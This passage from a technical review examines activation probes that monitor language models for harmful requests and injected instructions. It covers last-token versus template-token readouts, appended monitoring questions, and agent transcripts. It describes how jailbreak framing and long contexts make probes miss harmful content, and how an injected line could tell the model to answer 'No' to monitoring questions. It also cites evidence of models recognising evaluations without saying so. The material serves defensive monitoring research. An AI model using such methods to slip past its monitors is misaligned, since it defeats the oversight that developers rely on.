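The second row is why a developer should train a new probe at each distance. Without the new probes, the developer might conclude that the information was gone, when adding long transcripts to the training data would have fixed the problem. The problems in the third and fourth rows are harder to fix. The property could still be present in a nonlinear form or at another layer, which the developer can check with a small neural network and probes at every layer. If those fail too, more training data for the final-token probe is unlikely to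 help much.

The developer can test whether the model can still retrieve the instruction by replacing the neutral ending with a question about it. A high score only with the question would mean that the information is still in the stored keys and values but does not reach the last token unprompted. A low score in both cases would suggest that the model has trouble retrieving the instruction at that distance even when asked about it.

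AUROCs computed separately at each distance can miss a shift in scores between distances. If long transcripts raise the scores of harmless and injected cases equally, the AUROC stays at 0.95, but a threshold set on short transcripts produces far too many false alarms. The developer should also apply the short-distance threshold to the long transcripts and record the false-positive rate and the share of injected instructions it catches.

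## Choosing the token to read and adding a question before it

"The last token" of a conversation can mean several tokens, because a chat model receives each conversation in a template, a fixed pattern of tokens that marks where turns begin and end. *Many Are My Names* (2026) lists five tokens between turns for Gemma models: an end-of-turn marker, a newline, a start-of-turn marker, the word "model" and another newline. A developer could read the last word of the user's message, any of these five tokens, or the last token of an added question. All these positions can attend to the whole transcript, but their activations hold different information.

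### What each position is likely to hold

At the last word of the message, the activation starts from that word's embedding, and the model uses it to predict how the text continues. It should therefore mostly represent the word, its sentence and the subject of the message. But the last word differs between conversations, which adds noise and can reveal the label. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that the harmful prompts in one collection all ended in a full stop, while the harmless prompts in another usually did not. A classifier that checked only the punctuation would have looked almost perfect, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation.

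Template tokens are the same in every conversation, so any difference between two activations at such a token must have come through attention. The end-of-turn marker is the first position where the activations can reflect that the message is complete, so it is a natural summary token. The final template token comes directly before the reply, so it has to hold whatever determines the reply's first word, such as whether to refuse. *Many Are My Names* cites evidence that activations at this position also predict the emotion expressed in the reply.

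Sometimes the choice among template tokens hardly matters. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how much a model prefers a task, as measured by its choices between pairs of tasks. On Gemma-3-27B, predictions from the end-of-turn marker correlated at 0.87 with the measured preferences. Reading a later template token instead changed the correlation by at most 0.01.

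### When a few tokens make a difference

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 a question followed by either a short-term or a long-term choice, and trained linear probes to tell which choice the text contained. They first read the final template token, a newline after the word "assistant", and the probe at the best layer reached about 93% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.2% when they read the last token of the choice instead. They also computed a steering vector, the average difference between activations for the two kinds of choice, which researchers add to activations to shift a model's behaviour. Its length grew from 2.62 to 30.30 with the same change of token.

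A probe at the token that gave the first vector was right 93% of the time, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues go too far in calling that vector "essentially normalized noise". A longer vector means that the two averages are further apart, but how much this helps a probe depends on how widely the activations vary around them. The gain in accuracy also amounts to only about seven of the 120 prompts held out for testing, from a total of 600. Some of the gain may come from the last words of the choices, because the probe at the new position was already about 80% accurate at the lowest layer, where little information from other positions has arrived.

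The later template tokens did better in another of their experiments, in which the model itself had to choose between a short-term and a long-term option. The activations that preceded the two decisions overlapped heavily at the end-of-turn marker but were cleanly separated by the word "assistant", three tokens later. So a text's content may be clearest at the end of the text, while the model's decision may be clearest at the start of its reply.

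Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found the same division for harmful requests when they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template. When the model wrongly accepted a harmful instruction, the activation at the last instruction token resembled those for harmful instructions that it refused, while the activation at the last template token resembled those for harmless instructions that it accepted. The last instruction token therefore seems to encode whether the request is harmful, and the last template token whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

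To test whether the directions also have different effects, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence, because a direction that made only refusals more likely could not have produced it. The refusal direction may have left the answer at "No" simply by making words like "No" more likely.

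Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so a monitor that probes the last template token could miss them. On Qwen2, a classifier based on the harmfulness signal identified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect unsafe text.

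None of this solves the problem of distance, because the harmful request in these experiments ended just before the template began. In the 40,000-token transcript, the last word before the template is part of a question about a tax form. Reading there instead of at the final template token is only about five tokens closer to the instruction, which ended almost 37,000 tokens earlier.

A probe should be trained on activations from the position it will read. In four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer fitted one harm direction to the last template token and another to the highest values across the prompt's tokens. The two directions were about 73° apart, where 90° would mean no overlap. Each still ranked prompts well on the activations meant for the other, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.99, but an alarm threshold set on one kind of activation may not work on the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor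 the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a direction fitted at the last token did worse when applied to every token and judged by its highest score.

### Adding a question

Adding a question at the end of the text can change what information the model needs at the last token. If the question asks whether the transcript contains commands from an outsider, attention should bring evidence of them to that position. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) use a method they call prompted probing. They add a yes-or-no question to a passage, run the model up to the point where it would answer, and train a linear probe on the last token's activation.

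They tested two versions on a GPT-4o model. One mentions the task before the passage and asks the question again after it. The other puts all the added text after the passage. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, wrong answers in 10,000 question-answer pairs, and positive or negative sentiment in about 10,000 film reviews. The factual questions came from SimpleQA, a collection chosen to be difficult for GPT-4o.

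Tillman and Mossing compared these probes with ordinary last-token probes and with the model's own answer, measured as the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No". The ranking depended on the amount of training data:

- With few labelled examples, the question helped most. The prompted probe had its largest lead over the ordinary one, while the model's own answer, which needs no labels, was a strong competitor.
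- With many examples, the gap between the two probes narrowed, and both could outperform the model's answer. Their advantage was especially large for wrong answers to factual questions.

A probe can outperform the answer produced from the same activations because it learns from the labels which content counts as, say, "harassment", whereas the model's answer depends on how it interprets the word. Adding the model's answer to the probe's score did not substantially improve on the better of the two. Putting labelled examples in the prompt didn't help either, and it tended to make the model's answers worse for harassment and violence.

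Prompted probes also generalized fairly well to unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on single messages and tested them on longer conversations. In every comparison, prompted probes did at least as well on the unfamiliar data as ordinary probes that performed equally well on familiar data.

Probes worked almost as well when the question came only after the passage as when it came both before and after. This is a little surprising, because a question placed first can affect how the model processes every token of the passage. The result is convenient for monitoring, since people usually want to ask about a conversation only after it has taken place.

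Besides adding a question, Tillman and Mossing rewrote each conversation for the prompted probes as plain text inside a single user message, while the ordinary probes read it in its original chat format. Some of the improvement could therefore come from presenting the conversation as material to be judged. The moderation passages were typically hundreds of tokens long, so the results don't show that adding a question can help recover information from 37,000 tokens back.

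The wording of the question probably matters too. The guardrails in the LongGuard experiments missed most harmful passages in long texts even when given a general question about safety, and Mistral-7B found distant codes far more reliably when the request repeated a word that appeared next to the code. Asking about forwarding invoices would therefore probably reveal the injected instruction more reliably than asking about suspicious commands in general, but the developer does not know in advance what an attacker will ask for.

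### Asking at an earlier point

A developer can also ask about the transcript at an earlier point by cutting the cache of stored keys and values there and appending a short text. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, used this method to find when a model becomes able to give an answer. Qwen3-14B received a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, together about 106,000 tokens, and reasoned in writing about which codes applied. Each code begins with a letter for a broad area of medicine. Saha Roy cut the cache at some point in the reasoning, appended "So the code here is", and measured at the last token how strongly the model preferred the letter it eventually wrote. This measurement uses the model's next-token scores instead of a trained probe.

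Saha Roy counted the letter as available if the model favoured it over all other letters combined by about 7 to 1, and continued to do so at every later point. In 36% of 2,064 cases, the letter became available during the reasoning written since the previous code, typically 7 tokens before the model wrote it. With the cache cut before any reasoning, the model gave the right letter this clearly in only 3% of cases, even though it had the whole discharge summary in its context. A monitor's question may likewise fail if the answer takes several steps of reasoning, because a single reading gives the model no room to write them out.

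Saha Roy also tested how much the wording mattered. With the cache cut right before the code, four different endings produced a clear and correct letter in 64% to 73% of cases. Three of them, tried at earlier points in 1,861 cases, gave these results:

| Appended text | Available during the latest reasoning | Median distance before the letter | No clear answer even just before the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
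| "So the code here is" | 36.1% | 7 tokens | 31.7% |
| "The corresponding ICD-10-CM code is" | 43.2% | 8 tokens | 27.1% |
| A third wording, the weakest in a small pilot | 43.6% | 7 tokens | 31.1% |

The typical distance barely changed, and Saha Roy concludes that the timing is a property of the reasoning, not the wording. This is too strong for individual cases, because each alternative wording put only about 80% of them in the same category as the first wording did. That is tolerable when studying averages, but a monitor has to judge each transcript separately, so the developer should choose one wording, use it to train the probe and set the threshold, and treat any later change of wording as a new monitor.

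Zhang and colleagues append one to five learned vectors instead of a written question, so they don't have to choose its wording. The vectors pass through a small extra layer that some models have for drafting upcoming tokens, and this layer can attend to the whole text. One task was to detect user messages that contradict the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. On Qwen3.5-9B, a nonlinear probe on the last token was 80.2% accurate, and adding a single learned vector raised this to 90.1%. Gains on three other models were similar. But training the vectors requires labelled data, and nobody can read them to check what question they stand for.

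### What a question costs

Suppose a developer appends a question and the template tokens after it, 20 tokens in total, to the 40,000-token transcript. The transcript is still an unmodified prefix of the new text, so the model can reuse all of the transcript's stored keys and values and process only the 20 new tokens. *KV-LTM* (2026) calls this prefix-exact reuse.

Adding a 20-token question to a 40,000-token transcript increases compute by 20/40,000, or 0.05%, in the parts of the model that process each token separately. Attention compute increases by about 0.1%, because every question token can attend to the entire transcript. Each head compares about 20 × 40,000 = 800,000 more pairs of positions, on top of about 800 million for the transcript itself. The total increase is therefore between 0.05% and 0.1%. Saha Roy's readings, on much longer prompts, took about a tenth of a second each.

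Placing the question first takes far more compute, because it changes the keys and values of every token that follows. Rewriting the transcript as plain text, as Tillman and Mossing did, also takes far more compute. The table shows how many tokens the model must process in addition to the original conversation.

| Where the question goes | 1 question | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after a rewritten transcript | About 40,000 | About 400,000 |
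| After a rewritten transcript | About 40,000 | About 40,200 |
| After the original transcript, with stored keys and values | 20 | 200 |

Tillman and Mossing's results cover the first two rows. A developer who wants the savings in the third row has to check that the probe works just as well when the question follows the original chat format. The savings also depend on the cache still being in memory. In a model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number, the transcript's keys and values take up about 5.2 gigabytes, while those for the question take up only 2.6 megabytes. The model should therefore process the question using the existing cache rather than a copy.

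Adding the question doesn't change the main conversation, because the server can process the question on a separate branch, read the probe, discard the 20 tokens and generate the reply from the original cache. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested such branches in a model that passes each token through its layers several times. The branches did not affect one another, and reusing the cache gave the same results as recomputing everything, apart from rounding differences.

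### How asking can change the result

Each question needs its own branch, and the monitor can detect only what the developer thought to ask about. The overhead is modest for ten questions, but this approach rules out searching a stored activation later for a property that nobody had in mind.

A more basic limitation is that the probe reads the model's state after the question, which may differ from its state without one. Saha Roy showed this by switching off the 16 attention heads most responsible for the early answers, over the stretch of reasoning where they acted. The model's preference for the right letter fell when it was forced to answer early, but only about a quarter as much when it eventually wrote the code. The appended text drew on a computation that contributed little to the model's actual decision.

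Results with and without a question can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of whether Claude models recognise that they are being evaluated. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% of cases with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6. The newer model may have recognised more tests without mentioning it, or the question may have prompted the recognition. These figures cannot distinguish the two explanations.

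How much this matters depends on the target. If the target is a fact about the text, such as whether the transcript contains an injected instruction, it does no harm if the model detects the instruction only when asked. But if the target is the model's state in the original conversation, such as whether it suspects a test or is about to forward the invoices, the question can create the state that the monitor is supposed to detect.

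Tillman and Mossing warn that a model could also learn to treat a monitoring question as a signal to hide unsafe outputs, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments. An ordinary probe avoids this risk because it adds no text. A simpler risk is that an attacker could add a sentence to the web page telling the model to answer "No" to any question about hidden instructions, since the branch can attend to the injected text too. The developer should therefore include such sentences in the probe's training and test data.

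## Evidence that is visible earlier but missing at the last token

A final-token probe can score a prompt as safe even though the same probe gives high scores to the harmful request inside it. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) finds this in jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in longer framing text. Each jailbreak is a single prompt rather than a long transcript, but the experiment directly compares the probe's scores on the harmful request with its score at the last token.

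### The same requests with and without framing

Doda tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The probes follow the design of *SafeSwitch* (2025), in which a probe's alarm triggers steps to make the output safer. Doda's probes compute 64 weighted sums of the activation at the last prompt token, turn them into a probability that the prompt is unsafe, and raise an alarm if it exceeds 0.5. Doda trained them on harmful requests and harmless prompts, without any framing.

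The test used new harmful requests, both plain and inside framing templates. It also used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plain | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests, wrapped | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

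The probes caught at least 96% of plain requests from two other collections, so unfamiliar requests don't explain the drop. Probes for harmful input often do worse on unfamiliar data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports accuracy above 98% on familiar data and drops of 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. Doda's comparison is more informative because the requests stay the same and only the text around them changes. The false alarms are also typical. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that similar probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

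Doda argues that a lower threshold wouldn't help, because it would flag even more of XSTest. That is true if all prompts share one threshold. But the XSTest prompts have no framing, and if framing lowers every score, a separate, lower threshold for framed prompts might work well. Testing this requires harmless requests inside the same templates, which Doda's experiments don't include.

Wider probes didn't reliably help either. With 1,024 weighted sums instead of 64, detection of wrapped requests rose to 78.0% for Llama and 87.6% for Mistral, but fell to 55.7% for OLMo3. Doda concludes that the probe's capacity is not the bottleneck. However, the wider probes were trained on the same plain prompts, so nothing in training rewarded using a direction that matters only when there is framing. These results therefore don't show whether the last activation contains the evidence.

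### Scores along the prompt

Doda then applied the same probes, without retraining, to every token of the prompts they had missed. By matching tokens, Doda located the original request in 40% of these prompts. In each of those, the probe's highest score within the request was above the threshold, but its score at the last token was below it.

| Model | Missed prompts | Request located | Average highest score in the request | Average score at the last token |
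|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 250 | 87 | 0.998 | 0.174 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 | 65 | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| OLMo3-7B | 328 | 127 | 0.946 | 0.121 |

For plain harmful requests, the average score at the last token stayed between 0.889 and 0.996. Doda concludes that the failure is positional, meaning the probe can detect the request at the request's own tokens but not at the last token.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak, because the highest of many scores is often high by chance. When scored by their maximum over all tokens, every wrapped prompt was flagged in all three models, but so was every harmless XSTest prompt. For Llama, the highest score in these XSTest prompts averaged 0.998, the same as in the located harmful requests. The probes were trained only on last-token activations, so their scores in the middle of a sentence may mean little.

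Harmless prompts, like missed jailbreaks, can produce a high score followed by a collapse. Doda acknowledges that a single high score is unreliable and suggests looking for this pattern instead. Llama's XSTest scores fell from an average maximum of 0.998 to 0.229 at the last token, compared with a fall from 0.998 to 0.174 in the missed jailbreaks. A better test would place a harmless request of the same length in the same template and compare the highest scores within the two requests. Developers can also limit these false alarms by training probes on scores pooled from all tokens.

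### The share of a direction that affects the probe

Doda also examined how the missed prompts differ from others at the last token. The probe's 64 weighted sums are all it takes from an activation of 4,096 numbers, so most changes to the activation barely affect them. Any difference d between two activations has one part that changes the sums and another that leaves them all the same. Doda measures the first part's share of the squared length:

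share = |Pd|² / |d|²

Here Pd is the part of d that changes the sums. If d has length 5 and Pd has length 1, the share is 1/25, or 4%. Doda computed it for differences between the average activations of several groups:

| Difference between group averages | Llama | Mistral | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful minus harmless training prompts | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| Missed jailbreaks minus harmless training prompts | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
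| Caught minus missed jailbreaks | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

Only about 3% of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts therefore affects the probe. For plain harmful requests, the share is three to five times as large. This comparison is more meaningful than the 3% alone, because a random direction would have an average share of 64/4,096, or 1.6%, and even the difference that the probe learned to detect has a share of only about 10%.

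Even that comparison is partly circular. Doda selected the missed jailbreaks because the probe gave them low scores, so their average should be close to that of harmless prompts in the part of the activation that the probe uses. The missed jailbreaks did differ from harmless training prompts in other ways, but the framing text could cause those differences whether or not the request is harmful.

### A model of the whole sequence

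To test whether the rest of the prompt contains what the last-token probe misses, Doda built a classifier called a PCA-HMM:

1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the 64 directions in which the training activations vary most, and reduces each token's activation to 64 numbers.
2. Doda fits one hidden Markov model (HMM) to plain harmful prompts and another to harmless ones. Each HMM treats a prompt as a sequence that switches between two unobserved states, and each state has its own bell curve for each of the 64 numbers.
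3. For a new prompt of T tokens, the classifier computes how probable the sequence z is under each HMM and takes the average difference per token:

score = (1/T) × [log p_harmful(z) − log p_harmless(z)]

4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on the plain training prompts.

The PCA-HMM caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed: 236 of 250 for Llama, 106 of 118 for Mistral and 310 of 328 for OLMo3. It also flagged less of XSTest than those probes did, at 9.5% for Llama, 15.0% for Mistral and 6.0% for OLMo3.

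Doda presents this as a diagnostic, not a working detector, and has not tested it against attackers who adapt to it or on jailbreaks of controlled length. Length could matter, because longer XSTest prompts tended to get higher scores (rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48). Wrapped prompts also contain a lot of unusual text that XSTest prompts lack. The PCA-HMM might therefore be detecting the framing rather than the harmful request. Ruling this out would require testing harmless requests in the same templates.

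Averaging over tokens would also dilute the signal from a short instruction in a long transcript. Suppose each of the 40 tokens in the invoice instruction adds 2 to the difference in log probability, and each of the other 39,960 tokens subtracts 0.1. The score is then (80 − 3,996)/40,000, or about −0.098, compared with −0.1 for a transcript without the instruction.

### Lost from the last activation, or in another direction

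Doda's results have two main explanations. The last activation may not contain the evidence in any usable form, or it may encode the evidence in a direction that the probe never learned.

Experiments on guardrail models support the idea that less evidence reaches the last token. When Chen and colleagues let six guardrails read only the harmful passage in a text, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the guardrails read an equal amount of random harmless text instead, detection fell to 24.0%. Chen and colleagues also multiplied the last token's attention to the harmful passage by eight in the 5% of heads that most consistently selected such passages. This raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. So the amount of attention affects detection, although this intervention recovered only a small part of what was missing.

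*TrajGuard* (2026) reports that activations for jailbreaks often overlap with those for harmless prompts at the end of the prompt, then move towards the harmful region as the model writes. The model might be retrieving the request from its stored keys and values while writing, but the harmful text it has just written could also cause the shift.

Other results suggest that the evidence is often still present at the last token. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) trained a last-token method on data that included disguised requests. The method finds a harm direction at each layer and classifies the prompt by how its position along those directions changes with depth. On a separate collection of jailbreaks, its F1 (a score lowered by both misses and false alarms) was between 92.1 and 98.4 out of 100 for four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. With OLMo2-7B, the last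 layer alone scored 96.3. However, a classifier that used only that model's embedding layer, before any attention, scored 94.2, so vocabulary may explain much of the success.

The method did worse when more text followed the request. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding 200 harmless tokens reduced F1 from 86.3 to 81.5 on another dataset. Random directions scored 77.2 without the added tokens, so the drop was about half of the method's original lead over them.

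A probe fitted to an earlier version of a model can also fail when the evidence is still decodable. Llorente-Saguer fitted a harm direction to the base version of Gemma-3-1B and applied it to the chat version, using activations combined over all the prompt's tokens. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 17.5% of harmful prompts, while a direction fitted to the chat version detected 75.1%.

Doda's probes may also have learned the wrong property. Models usually refuse plain harmful requests, so a probe trained on them can learn to detect that the model is about to refuse instead of detecting harm. Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that suppress the refusal signal but not the harm signal, and such a probe would miss them. *HARC* (2026) found that one kind of framing suppressed the refusal direction, another the harm direction, and a third both.

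For single prompts, it seems more likely that most of the evidence is still there in a direction the probe never learned, because last-token methods can do well when their training data include disguised requests. For a short passage tens of thousands of tokens back, a real loss is more plausible. Three tests would help distinguish the explanations:

1. Put harmless requests into the same templates, and check whether the original probe ranks wrapped harmful prompts above wrapped harmless ones.
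2. Train a new last-token probe on both kinds of wrapped prompt, and test it on new requests and templates.
3. Swap a harmful request for a harmless one of the same length in an otherwise identical prompt, and compare how far the last activation moves with how much it normally varies between prompts.

The first two tests have four likely outcomes:

| Effect of the framing | AUROC of the original probe | AUROC of a new probe |
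|---|---|---|
| It lowers all scores by a similar amount | High | High |
| It leaves the evidence in a direction the original probe ignores | Near 0.5 | High |
| It reverses the direction | Below 0.5 | High |
| It makes the evidence too weak to read | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 |

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a case like the first row, in which harmful and harmless activations stayed separable during training but all moved towards the safe side of a fixed probe's threshold. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses newly trained probes to distinguish the second and fourth rows. In one experiment the new probes also failed, so the paper concluded that the training had removed the information. In another, adjusting the activations with a fitted linear map and a shift restored the old probe's performance in all nine cases.

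If a new probe fails, the third test can show whether anything from the request reaches the last token. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered the activations of one sentence in a list of nine and compared later activations with those from an unaltered run. The alteration changed activations at later tokens, and this effect disappeared when they blocked all attention to the altered sentence.

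Rubin and colleagues also show why a previously trained probe's failure is weak evidence that information is lost. In untrained networks, their probes identified the altered sentence in new numbered lists 21% to 29% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. When they removed the numbering, the same probes fell to about chance. They point out that this drop does not show the information was gone.

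Framing can also disguise a request so thoroughly that the prompt itself contains less evidence of harm. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that raw probe scores cannot distinguish a worse representation from data that carry less information. A developer could check whether the framing removed evidence by having people judge the framed prompts.

### Representations that change over a conversation

Context can also reverse a direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They completed yes-or-no questions with both answers, read the activation at the answer token, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. A question's margin is the classifier's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one. If the scores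 are 3 and −2, the margin is 5, and if they swap, it is −5.

In the simplest test, the user told the model it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges with reversed answers, the margin on basic science questions became negative. The direction might therefore have represented which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which answer was true. To find a more robust direction, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data.

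The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious. In another, the model discussed the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Margins became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, but stayed roughly the same for basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The model's own answers showed a similar pattern:

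| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not applicable | 0% |

The "correct" answers about machine consciousness are debatable, so the chakra conversation is the clearer case.

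Replaying a conversation from another source had a similar effect to having the model write one itself. In an argument between two speakers about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. When the model criticised its earlier answers about chakras in a final exchange, the margin partly recovered but did not become positive. Lampinen and colleagues attribute these changes to the role the model is playing, not to a change in what it believes.

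The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change. Qwen3 14B also showed a reversal in the opposite-day test, but it answered the harder questions too poorly to be used in the other tests. The study covers few conversations, and asking the questions may have affected the representations. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) had already found that truth probes respond to context that should not affect whether a statement is true.

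In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found a related effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Tran trained a probe to predict whether the model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged to later answers. When the user asked again and the model stayed wrong, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The score tracked the answer the model kept rather than whether it was correct. On questions not used to train the probe, results from Llama-3-8B gave some support for this finding, but results from four other models did not.

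A late reading may therefore reflect how a statement is currently framed in the conversation rather than whether it was true when it appeared. Suppose a web page at token 3,000 falsely says that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the participants later treat this as fact. A probe for false claims might flag the statement at token 3,000 but not when it comes up again near token 40,000.

More training data may not fix this. If one number in the activation shows whether the conversation treats the statement as true, and another shows whether the conversation reverses the truth, a linear probe cannot combine the two in the way needed. A score saved at token 3,000 avoids the problem, because later text cannot change the activation there.

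## Detecting injected instructions from the last token and ruling out shortcuts

Final-token probes achieve some of their best published scores when detecting injected instructions that a model has just processed, with AUROCs from 0.93 to above 0.99 on models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters. But much of this success depends on which harmless cases the researchers used for comparison, and nearly all of it involves instructions that appeared shortly before the probed token.

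### The change in activation around a document

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, started from the idea that reading a document should not change what a model takes its task to be. Their method reads the last token twice, once with only the user's request in the prompt and once with the retrieved document added:

activation delta = activation with request and document − activation with request alone

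A logistic regression then classifies the delta as clean or injected. The subtraction removes much of the variation due to the request itself. Both prompts ended by asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, much like the added questions Tillman and Mossing tested later. In a small trial on Mistral 7B, probes did equally well without this ending.

The data contained more than 500,000 examples. Each paired a task, such as answering a question or summarising, with text from a question-answering dataset. The injected versions had a second task at the beginning, middle or end of the text. The injected tasks in the training data were harmless, while those in the test data included jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks. Some test documents had several paragraphs, to check that the probe was not just detecting extra length.

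In five models with about 32 to 40 layers, AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.83 at the lowest layer tested and at least 0.95 at all the others. In Llama-3 70B it peaked at 0.994 and fell to 0.933 by the last layer. The location of the injection made little difference. A second classifier, which measured how far the document had moved the activations from those for the request alone, gave similar distances for all three locations, though somewhat larger ones for injections at the end. But the documents were short, so even an injection at the beginning was close to the last token. On a private test set that included documents of over 10,000 tokens, AUROC was 0.934, or 0.989 after retraining. That set also included other languages, unusual encodings and code, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

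The most demanding control used clean documents that contained the same questions as the injected documents, but phrased as part of the prose ("you may be wondering"). In Phi-3 3.8B, AUROC dropped to 0.58 at layer 7 but stayed at about 0.99 from layer 15 up, so the later layers could distinguish a command from a passing mention of the same question. Abdelnabi and colleagues leave open whether the activations encode the meaning of the task or structural cues, such as an instruction in an unusual place.

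The score also seems to depend on whether the model treats the text as instructions. When Mixtral summarised real chat logs, which are full of requests, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents. It fell to 0.54 when the prompt included a firm instruction to ignore requests in the logs. A probe meant to record every injected instruction might therefore miss some in applications that warn the model about them.

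### Injection exposure in agents

Agents are a harder case because they read many pieces of outside text over several turns. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. Attackers hide tasks in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads through its tools. The researchers read the activation just before each of the agent's replies and labelled it positive if the latest tool output contained an injection and negative otherwise.

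They trained a linear probe at each layer on eight combinations of application, attack wording and system prompt, and tested the probes on 16 combinations in which all three were new.

| Model | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 0.934 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | 0.977 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | 0.951 |
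| GLM-5.2 (753B) | 38 of 78 | 0.948 |
| Kimi-K3 (2.8T) | 92 of 93 | 0.960 |

The paper also reports 0.977 for Kimi-K3. All these scores are slightly inflated because Dong and colleagues picked each layer by its performance on the test data. The best layer for Qwen3.5-9B is so early that the model has had little chance to compute whether a command conflicts with the user's request, so the probe may be detecting wording or formatting instead. For Gemma-4-31B, the problem is the template, which usually ends in one token after a tool output and in another before any tool has run. Since positives follow tool outputs, a probe can rule out some of the negatives from the identity of the readout token alone.

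The probe was trained to stop firing once a newer tool output arrives, because the label then returns to negative even though the injection is still in the context. To test for a longer-lasting trace, Dong and colleagues relabelled every moment after an injection as positive and trained new probes on Qwen3-8B. These reached AUROCs of 0.874 to 0.932 across the held-out sets, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for the original label.

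Some trace of the injection therefore seems to last into later turns, but these figures probably overstate how much. The positives still include the easy case, the moment right after the injection. If those made up half the positives and had an AUROC of 0.97, an overall AUROC of 0.90 would leave only 0.83 for the rest. Turn number also becomes a better predictor under this label, because a run stays positive once it has turned positive. And if the agent obeyed the injection, the probe could be detecting the agent's own later actions instead. The runs were also short, with a median of three or four turns.

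The trace seems to fade quickly as the turn continues. On new combinations, the best probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.98 near the start of the reply, 0.94 after the model's written reasoning and 0.79 after its tool call. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 0.94, 0.84 and 0.71. Replies from three Qwen models averaged about 350 to 550 tokens, far fewer than 37,000. But the last token of a tool call varies more than a template token does, which may account for part of the drop.

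Dong and colleagues considered whether their probes relied on shortcuts. The gap between training and held-out scores shrank as they added training data, which they took as a sign that the probes relied on shortcuts less. Probes trained on AgentDojo also scored 0.965 on data from two other benchmarks. However, a held-out test can reveal only shortcuts that fail on the new data. If injections appear at similar points in every application, a probe that relies on turn number will still pass.

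### Clean twins and look-alikes

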